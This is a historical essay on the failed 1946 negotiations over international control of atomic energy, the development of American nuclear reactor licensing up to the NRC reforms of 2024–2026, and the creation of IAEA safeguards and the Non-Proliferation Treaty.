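Under the American sequence of steps, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing where its uranium was and how much it had, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more until some unspecified later stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticised this in a letter to Truman in July 1946 that became public in September. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world. He argued that it was asking Moscow to show both cards at once, and telling it that afterwards "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

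Each side's proposed order would have left the other exposed if the process had stopped after one step. Under the American order, the United States would have kept its whole arsenal and gained a map of Soviet uranium, a disclosure the Soviet Union could not undo. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have given up its bombs, and the Soviet Union could then have refused to sign the second agreement, on inspection. Soviet negotiators admitted that nothing guaranteed a second agreement. The American loss would have been partly reversible, because the factories and the know-how would remain, but Washington could not have known whether the Soviets were building bombs in the meantime. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

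Smaller steps might have reduced these risks, but only if both sides had something of similar value to give up at each step. But in 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs to trade and could offer little except information and access.

Inspection posed a related problem, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe using work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An agreement is possible only if a country can safely let inspectors see enough to rule out a secret bomb programme. In 1946, inspectors would have needed to see much of the Soviet Union, because a plant could be anywhere in a vast closed country. Soviet rulers could safely show them very little, because they were anxious to hide how weak the war had left the country and feared what openness might do to their hold on power.

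The Soviets also had a military reason to resist inspection. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Such an attack was impractical partly because American planners didn't know where the targets were, and inspectors would have found out. The Americans also had a reason to avoid thorough inspection, which would have shown Moscow how small their arsenal was. In January 1946 one group of American military planners assumed the United States had 196 bombs, when it had about seven.

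### The vote, and whether it could have gone differently

At the end of December 1946 the United Nations commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not pass the Security Council without Soviet support because the Soviet Union had a veto there. Less than a week before the vote, Kurchatov's group had started the first Soviet reactor, in Moscow. Baruch resigned, and the talks continued for nearly three more years without getting closer to agreement. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, but its endorsement was not binding.

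Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that neither government was really negotiating by the middle of 1946. In their account, the American administration had given up hope and continued the talks for propaganda, while the Soviets also wanted propaganda, along with whatever they could learn about the American programme. Williams quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

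Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than it needed. Besides the problems of sequence and inspection, many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were destroying trust, and Stalin had committed himself to a bomb of his own after Hiroshima. Better-organised policymaking in Washington would probably not have changed the outcome. The circumstances that might have done so are, in their view, remote:

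- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia conflict much less.
- They are equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
- Their leaders look much further ahead, or fear an arms race far more.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by a preventive attack or by threats.

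The last of these would hardly count as an agreement. Only the fourth might have come about through better advice, and Bohr, Bush and Conant had already given that advice in 1944 without effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one, but most of the evidence about Stalin suggests that he would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain of this. If he was right, no change in the American offer would have been enough to secure Soviet agreement.

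Historians offer little support for the idea that the negotiations nearly succeeded. Vladislav Zubok comes closest when he speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating had he died in 1945. The people who saw missed chances were mostly participants. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on the negotiations for the State Department, pointed to a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control agency decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans could have asked which cases those were and shifted the argument from the veto to the agency's powers, a less sensitive subject, but they held to their original position. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leadership directly instead of relying on the United Nations. Either course might have led to better talks, but neither man showed that Stalin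 would have stopped his bomb programme.

### August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Most American officials had expected a Soviet bomb later than Bush and Conant had. Groves had told the Interim Committee in 1945 that the Soviets would need about twenty years. One war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

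Groves reasoned mainly that Soviet industry was too crude, and that the Soviets lacked good uranium and could not quickly learn to use poor ore. In 1948 he compared Soviet and American industry as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He underestimated both Soviet engineers and Soviet access to ore. The Soviets also had help from spies and from the Smyth report, which Groves had supported publishing and which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

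These estimates made it easier for Washington to refuse a compromise, since a country that expects to be the only one with the bomb for twenty years loses little by waiting. Given Stalin's own plans, they probably explain the firm American position better than the failure of the talks. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it first tested in November 1952. By 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

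## From 1947: how power reactors came to be licensed

Until 1954 the American government owned every reactor in the country and judged for itself whether each one was safe. Fermi's group ran the first in 1942 under the stands of a disused football field in Chicago, and the first big plutonium reactor started up in 1944 at Hanford, in Washington State. Neither needed a licence from anyone outside the bomb project. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the government's reactors in 1947 but had no central regulatory office before 1954, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors today.

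Licensing began when private companies wanted reactors of their own.

### Distance, then containment

In June 1947 the commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of leading nuclear experts under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee could only advise. Some of Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Engineers usually learn from failures, but one bad reactor failure might endanger a city, so the committee tried to identify possible failures on paper. The designers of each reactor had to describe the worst accident they could imagine and show how they would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one, and if it succeeded, it sent the designers back to their analysis. The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and he resigned after one meeting.

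The early reactors had no sealed building around them, so the public's main protection was distance. By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how far away people should live:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Many accounts date the rule to 1950, the year of the committee's summary report. The committee assumed that half of the fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, would escape in a cloud. After allowing for weather and evacuation, it accepted a dose of 300 roentgens, enough to kill some people, at the edge of the circle. The square root makes sense if the amount released rises in proportion to power and the dose falls with the square of the distance.

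Under this rule, a reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed a radius of one mile, and the radius grew with the square root of thermal power. A large modern power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to make 1,000 megawatts of electricity, so it would need a radius of about 17 miles. That circle covers some 940 square miles, about three times the land area of New York City. Because the area was proportional to power, building bigger reactors would not have reduced the land needed per megawatt.

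Such distances were tolerable for a few government reactors in the desert, but power companies wanted plants near their customers because long transmission lines are expensive. General Electric's designers got around this by enclosing a naval test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Almost all later American power reactors had a containment building of some kind. If the building lets out only a ten-thousandth as much radioactive material as the committee had assumed, the same calculation reduces the distance from 17 miles to about 300 yards.

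Safety then depended on how well the containment building held. In 1958 the commission's safety advisers considered a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota. The company calculated that after a complete meltdown, leakage from the containment could give someone at the site boundary a radiation dose of 4,800 rem to the thyroid over eight hours. Clifford Beck, who led the commission's hazard reviews, said later that year that anything above 200 rem would concern him. The advisers also thought 4,800 rem was much too high to accept as a standard, but they approved the site with conditions about leakage and extra land.

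The commission adopted general site criteria only in 1962. According to the NRC's copy of the accompanying guides, applicants had to calculate the distances from the reactor to the edge of an area under the owner's control, to the outer edge of a surrounding zone with few enough people to evacuate, and to the nearest densely populated centre.

### Private reactors and the two-step licence

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mainly for prestige. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop useful nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that forecasts at the time showed no immediate need for the electricity. The act let companies own reactors and see much of the technical data that the 1946 act had kept secret, while the government continued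 to own the fuel.

A company needed a permit to build a plant and then a license to run it. The commission granted the construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk. When the plant was finished, the commission checked it against the safety requirements and decided whether to license its operation. Regulators could therefore let construction start while they were still working on safety questions, which suited a technology that was changing quickly. The drawback was that they had to make the final decision after the company had spent most of its money.

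Congress also told the commission to impose as little regulation on these early power reactors as public safety allowed. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Most of his colleagues agreed. The staff judged each application individually because nobody knew enough to write general standards.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a reactor on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more fissile material than it consumes. Engineers understood breeders much less well than water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's committee, privately told the commission that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public.

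In June, while his staff were still reviewing the application, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he intended to be at the groundbreaking on 8 August. The day after Strauss spoke, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it only in confidence to the congressional committee that oversaw its work. On 2 August it granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the commission would not ordinarily have issued a permit in such circumstances, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

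Trade unions led by the United Auto Workers challenged the permit, and an appeals court set it aside in 1960. The Supreme Court restored it in June 1961 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the commission could wait until the operating licence stage to make its definite finding on safety. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, argued that once a company had invested millions, momentum would favour the company.

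The advisers' caution looked more justified in October 1966, when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled the reactor. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) report that two of the 103 fuel assemblies melted but no radiation escaped. Their history of reactor regulation, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, favours building more plants and rejects the later claim that "we almost lost Detroit".

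### What an accident might cost

In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission sent Congress WASH-740, a study of major reactor accidents. An NRC chronology gives the study's worst case as 3,000 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The analysts assumed, as Teller's committee had, that half of the fission products escaped. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely but had no reliable way to calculate the probability. A mid-1960s revision for bigger reactors produced worse figures, and the commission didn't release it until 1973.

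Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but the reactor companies wanted further protection. A General Electric executive told Congress that without it the company would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago. Under the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, the government added $500 million of cover, and the combined $560 million became the limit on liability for one accident. That was 8 per cent of the damage in the WASH-740 worst case. Senator Clinton Anderson, a sponsor of the act, chose $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". Victims would have had to rely on Congress to vote money for any damage above the limit.

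Walker and Wellock call the act's motives largely promotional, but Anderson also used it to tighten licensing. Still angry about Fermi 1, he attached amendments that gave the safety advisers a permanent legal role, made their reports on applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The commission disliked the amendments but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

The main civilian rules were in place by the autumn of 1957. That August, nearly three years after the 1954 act, General Electric's Vallecitos reactor in California had become what the NRC's chronology lists as the first commercially licensed reactor to supply significant power to the grid. Utilities placed most of their orders in the second half of the 1960s or later, so the rules came before most of the use they governed. But the reactors that made plutonium for bombs never came under this licensing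 system, and the government continued to supervise them itself.

Congress created the licensing power by statute early on, but regulators learned much of what the detailed safety rules should require only after companies had ordered or built large plants.

### One commission with two jobs

The 1954 act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for promoting civilian nuclear power and for making it safe, as well as for building weapons. After the Fermi 1 dispute, congressional staff considered separate agencies but decided against them, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff a purely regulatory agency. Combining promotion and regulation was reasonable for a small industry that might never have developed without help, but it worked badly once the industry grew.

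Manufacturers sold four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts of electricity, although nobody had yet run a plant much above 200. The commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent.

Larger reactors also weakened the case for relying on containment. A reactor's fuel continues to produce heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction stops, and a bigger reactor produces more of this heat. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 a task force concluded that if a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, molten fuel might break out of the building. Regulators could no longer assume that containment would hold, so they had to keep the fuel from melting.

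They had little evidence that they could. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected more, as the emergency system of a real plant would. Steam pressure kept the new water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it left through the same break. The tests showed that the commission's methods of predicting such an accident were unreliable, but not that real systems would fail, because a power reactor's core is twelve feet long and differs from the model in other ways.

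The commission had been moving money from this kind of research to its breeder reactor programme. It now tried to keep the test results quiet, even from its congressional overseers, while it wrote interim cooling standards. When the results became public, scientists in its own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and the final rule changed the interim standards in small but important ways. Walker and Wellock think the technical problem did less harm than the commission's haste and secrecy, which made it easy to believe that it put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety.

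The commission had similar trouble over the environment. It declined to regulate the hot water that plants released into rivers, arguing correctly that it had legal authority only over radiation. It then read a new environmental law so narrowly that in July 1971 a federal appeals court said its interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told the industry that the commission would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles.

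Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power went to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Reactor safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

### After Three Mile Island

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power occurred four years after the NRC began operating. On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain out of a reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which was working. About half of the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

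Regulators had spent a decade arguing about the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but this accident began with a small leak and got worse because people misunderstood their instruments. A 1975 NRC study that calculated accident probabilities had identified roughly this kind of risk, according to Longstreth and colleagues, but regulators still made limited use of such calculations.

The NRC then gave more attention to how companies ran their plants. It set stricter training requirements for operators, stationed two resident inspectors at every plant, and created an office to collect data on equipment failures and near misses. It also rewrote the rules on emergency planning and issued no new operating licences until February 1980. By 1987 it was issuing eight times as many fines as in 1978. A commission appointed by President Carter had found that some of the old promotional attitude survived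 among NRC officials, so moving safety regulation to a separate agency had not been enough to change how they worked.

### The case that licensing went too far

Critics of the NRC argue that by then regulators were suppressing a useful technology. They often cite the two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. The first took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence (1970 to 1976), and the second took thirteen (1974 to 1987).

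Delay is especially expensive for nuclear plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity, and the owner pays interest while waiting. A rule that changes during construction can also force builders to redesign or tear out finished work. The emergency cooling rules of the 1970s closed one plant and led to slow redesigns at others. Environmental reviews after the 1971 court decision added about two years to pending applications. By 1970, before that ruling, the average wait for a construction permit was already over 18 months according to Walker and Wellock, or 37 months according to Longstreth and colleagues.

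Companies already running plants complained that inspectors went beyond the written rules. In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study by the consultants Towers Perrin, in which 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The utilities stood to benefit from that finding, but the NRC's own inspector general also found that inspectors did not clearly understand how to focus on the most important hazards. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. In 2000 the agency introduced a system that grades problems by their effect on safety, which both the industry and a prominent critic of nuclear safety praised.

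A deeper objection is that the radiation rules give a cautious official no obvious point at which to stop requiring lower doses. The NRC assumes that any dose, however small, carries some risk, and it has required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limit. In 2021 the agency said it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause any extra disease, but it kept the assumption as a sound basis for protecting the public.

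A regulator also gets the blame for a reactor accident, but not for the air pollution from a coal plant that a utility builds instead. Longstreth and colleagues consider nuclear power far safer than coal and about as safe as renewable energy. If they are right, rules that pushed utilities towards coal probably caused deaths, even if each rule made reactors a little safer.

The American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. By then, American utilities had not ordered a reactor for eight years. Governments can fairly be criticized for applying their most demanding rules to civilian use while licensing boards reviewed no warheads. But it doesn't follow that reactor licensing enlarged the arsenals, or that easier licensing would have reduced them.

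### What the cost record supports

Construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s, partly because rules changed, as critics say. But comparisons usually start from prices that were misleadingly low. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. General Electric and Westinghouse went on to lose hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts, so part of the later rise happened because prices became realistic.

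Some of the trouble also came from building much larger plants before anyone had experience with them. Utilities had similar problems with their new coal stations, which had no nuclear regulator. In the 1970s growth in electricity demand slowed, while labour and borrowing became more expensive. Utilities placed their last orders of the period in 1978, before Three Mile Island. The Beaver Valley reactors share a site, but the second went through all of these changes as well as the new rules, so comparing the two can't show how much of the delay the NRC caused.

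The next round of building provides some evidence for both sides. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors under a newer process that combined the construction and operating licences, so that a company would not finish a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Utilities dropped most of the projects because of cheap natural gas, weak demand after the 2008 recession and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Only two of the reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, entered service, in 2023 and 2024, and their cost had more than doubled to over $30 billion. The builders had to make 180 small design changes, each requiring an NRC amendment. They were also working with an unfamiliar design, inexperienced suppliers and too few skilled workers.

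Longstreth and colleagues list regulatory and commercial causes without dividing the cost between them. On this evidence, regulation made American reactors slower to build and more expensive, especially when it changed midway through construction, but it probably didn't end the building boom alone. Regulators were also accused of being too strict partly because they had earlier been too lenient. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed large reactors before it understood them well, and the NRC then had to correct plants that companies had already designed or half built. A *Book Review* of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?* says early mistakes by both regulators and industry added to public mistrust, and finds that regulation improved mainly as people learned to measure risk better.

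### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. It lowered licensing fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to include in its mission that it should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and of ignoring the risks of other energy sources. He ordered it to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and to revise all its regulations within 18 months.

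The NRC had more than 25 rule changes under way by July 2026. In March it had also finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors of any technology, which Congress had ordered seven years earlier. In July it proposed a 553-page licensing overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It also proposed replacing the open-ended duty to reduce radiation doses with a graded one, while still assuming that every dose carries some risk. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would last well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*), which is past the president's deadline. The aim is to approve new reactors within 18 months.

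Reviews have already become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Faster reviews should reduce one source of cost, but nobody will know by how much until companies have built several of these plants.

The reforms have also revived the old question of the NRC's independence. The administration dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson and placed staff from its cost-cutting office at the agency. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, warned that this could weaken public trust. The Department of Energy is both promoting and authorising demonstration reactors, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. Under a rule the NRC completed in October 2026, companies can use results from those reactors when they apply for commercial licences. They must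 still show that their own plants meet NRC requirements and explain any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

In November the NRC announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would stop reviewing routine applications and concentrate on new kinds of reactor and important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee would still review a design as unfamiliar as Fermi 1 was in 1956.

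## 1953 to 1972: inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1953 the talks on international control had been over for four years, and Britain had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing bombs. Over the next two decades governments built a much more limited system than the one Lilienthal's consultants had designed. Countries kept their own reactors and fuel plants, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked their records of nuclear material, and most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make a bomb. The consultants had rejected a similar scheme. Its advantage was that governments would agree to it, though the Soviet Union resisted inspections for years and India never signed the treaty.

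### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and then worked there for more than twenty years, treats this "Atoms for Peace" plan in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* as an attempt at slow disarmament. If both superpowers contributed enough material, neither would have enough left for a knock-out blow. Eisenhower thought the plan could start without a worldwide system of inspection, the issue on which Baruch's plan had failed. The historian Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw public attention away from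 the bomb.

The plan failed completely as a disarmament measure because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had decided to shrink its arsenal. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. By Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, doubted this, but one of his officials told him that Molotov understood the physics better. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, the Americans replied only that "ways could be found". The United States went ahead partly because it expected the technology to spread anyway, through suppliers who cared less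 about what buyers did with it. By the end of 1959 it had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

At a huge scientific conference in Geneva in August 1955, France published the method for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. After that, only enrichment and bomb design remained secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which was supposed to keep plutonium out of weapons, wasn't founded until 1957.

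### Bargaining over the Statute

Eight Western and allied countries began drafting the agency's Statute in Washington in early 1955. The Soviet Union joined the talks that July. The group grew to twelve in 1956, with India and Brazil among the new members. A conference of 81 countries approved the text that October, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

A country that joined the new agency, the IAEA, had to pay its share of the budget but did not have to accept inspections. Inspectors could come only if the country obtained material or equipment through the agency, if it and its supplier asked the agency to check a sale, or if it volunteered. On paper, those inspectors had access "at all times to all places and data".

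India fought hardest against even these inspection rules. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that inspecting natural uranium would favour countries with their own ore, since they would not need to import any. India also planned to run its CIRUS reactor on natural uranium. Bhabha also objected to inspectors following material through each later generation of fuel, because a country that accepted help once might never be free of them. The draft would have let the agency demand custody of any plutonium a country didn't need for its reactors, which Bhabha complained would put countries under "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the agency's Board of Governors. France and Switzerland worked out a compromise on the plutonium, and India obtained wording that limited the agency's rights to those relevant to each project.

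The most useful clause allowed a country to ask the agency to inspect any of its own nuclear activities, and it later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Thailand proposed it, probably at American prompting. Some delegates thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would ask to be inspected.

Less than a week after the conference ended, Israel invaded Egypt, followed by Britain and France. After their humiliating withdrawal, the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, pressed ahead with a French bomb and agreed to supply Israel with a reactor at Dimona and the means to extract plutonium. The Statute, which France had helped draft, did not forbid the sale.

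### The first inspectors

In *Looking back*, Fischer says that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the IAEA, and that none looked likely to be achieved soon when the agency opened in 1957. The United States had done the most to create the agency, but American officials then bypassed it, preferring to sell reactors and fuel directly and inspect the buyers themselves. In 1958 they also agreed that EURATOM, the atomic body of the six countries in the European Community, could carry out its own inspections. Sterling Cole, the American who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower without success. The State Department cared more about binding West Germany into Western Europe.

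That decision lost the agency Soviet support because it meant IAEA inspectors would not go to West Germany, the country without the bomb that Moscow distrusted most. The Soviet Union sided with India on the Board, and in June 1958 they tried to stop the agency from setting up a safeguards division but lost by 17 votes to 6. Japan gave the division work by inviting inspection of a research reactor and its Canadian uranium. In January 1959 the Board approved special rules for that one reactor.

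General rules followed on 31 January 1961. They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. This limit excluded the large power stations that countries were planning, but included reactors that could be useful to a small weapons programme. A reactor running on natural uranium makes very roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. A 100-megawatt reactor could therefore make more than 20 kg a year, or two to three significant quantities.

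Governments were nervous about letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories. Under rules approved that June, a country could refuse any individual inspector and dictate the inspector's route. The agency had to give the country at least a week's notice of each visit, including the inspector's name and what the inspector would examine. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor that generated almost no power.

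### How the superpowers came to agree

In 1961 Soviet officials still described IAEA safeguards as a capitalist spider's web. In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend them to reactors of any size and told a startled Board that his country had always considered them the agency's most important task. The IAEA published the extension in April 1964. New rules replaced the 1961 document in 1965. The Board extended them in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories.

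The French negotiator Bertrand Goldschmidt attributed this change to the thaw that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles on the island brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Another possible cause is China. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that his country had given the Chinese almost everything they asked for, and had packed a prototype bomb for shipment before cancelling at the last moment. Fischer, who warns that Khrushchev is not always reliable, thinks the main cause was Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. This seems the most convincing explanation of why Moscow wanted inspectors in particular, since better relations with Washington gave it no special reason to support them.

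Ireland proposed a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in October 1958. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not give others control of them, and countries without them would not make or acquire any. The resolution was not binding, and for several years the superpowers could not agree on what "control" meant. In 1968, sponsors of a United Nations resolution on the finished treaty traced their work back to the 1961 vote.

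The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on nuclear testing first. Fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened the public since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In July 1963 negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. They could move quickly because they left out underground tests, which had divided them over inspections. Each side could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

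The treaty removed most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before. The treaty mattered more for countries without the bomb, because any that joined would have to test underground, which was harder. France and China refused to join. China exploded its first bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the three governments signed the treaty.

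By then Washington expected many more nuclear states. In early 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, gave Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might have the bomb within ten years. According to Asterisk, they were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Most were friendly to the United States. The superpowers therefore had a common interest in restraining countries on both sides of the Cold War, and each was best placed to press its own allies.

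The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO allies would own and crew together. The Soviet Union saw this as a way to give West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons. President Johnson let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 negotiators had worked out wording that banned the transfer of weapons or of control over them. The United States could therefore still keep its weapons in West Germany under American guard. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts in August 1967, with the article on inspections left blank.

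### The treaty's main articles

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has eleven articles, six of which contain most of the bargain. The full text is available from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office.

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The ban on help does not cover other nuclear-weapon states, so the United States could keep sharing bomb designs with Britain.

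In Article II, every other member promises in turn not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The article also covers "other nuclear explosive devices". Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas, so without this wording a country could have built a bomb and claimed it was for excavation. The article does not ban enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

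Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The first members had to begin talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring an agreement into force within eighteen months of starting them. The article also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply. For many years exporters generally took this to require safeguards only on the goods they sold, so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and build an uninspected one next to it.

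In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. This was the main material benefit for countries that gave up the bomb. The article also preserved the contradiction Molotov had pointed out. A country could lawfully acquire an enrichment plant, learn to run it well, and then leave the treaty on three months' notice under Article X.

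Article VI contains the promise to negotiate towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament. Several countries had wanted the treaty to name particular steps, such as a complete test ban or a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons. The superpowers refused, so the article obliges them to negotiate but does not specify any result.

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out how the treaty takes effect and which countries count as nuclear-weapon states. Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other countries had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, and they had done so by 5 March 1970.

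### A date that became a legal status

The Non-Proliferation Treaty turned a capability threshold into a permanent legal category by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a device before 1 January 1967. Because that date had already passed, no government could hurry to test a bomb before signing and claim the better terms. The negotiators also chose an event that was hard to dispute, since outsiders can usually detect an explosion, while the existence of an untested bomb may remain unconfirmed for decades.

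A state's status under the treaty can't change, because it depends on whether the state had tested a bomb before the cut-off. If Britain scrapped its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX, and the promise in Article II would still not apply to it. India would remain a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty's terms however many warheads it built, so it could join only by giving them all up. The same applies to Israel, which had not openly tested a bomb before the cut-off.

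The date did solve the problem of who goes first, which Baruch and Gromyko had failed to solve. Under the 1968 treaty, the countries with bombs gave up none at the start, while those without them gave up only the option of acquiring them, which many did not intend to use. The superpowers would almost certainly have refused a treaty that required them to disarm first. It is less clear whether they could have accepted a firmer promise to disarm later, because they never had to choose between that and having no treaty.

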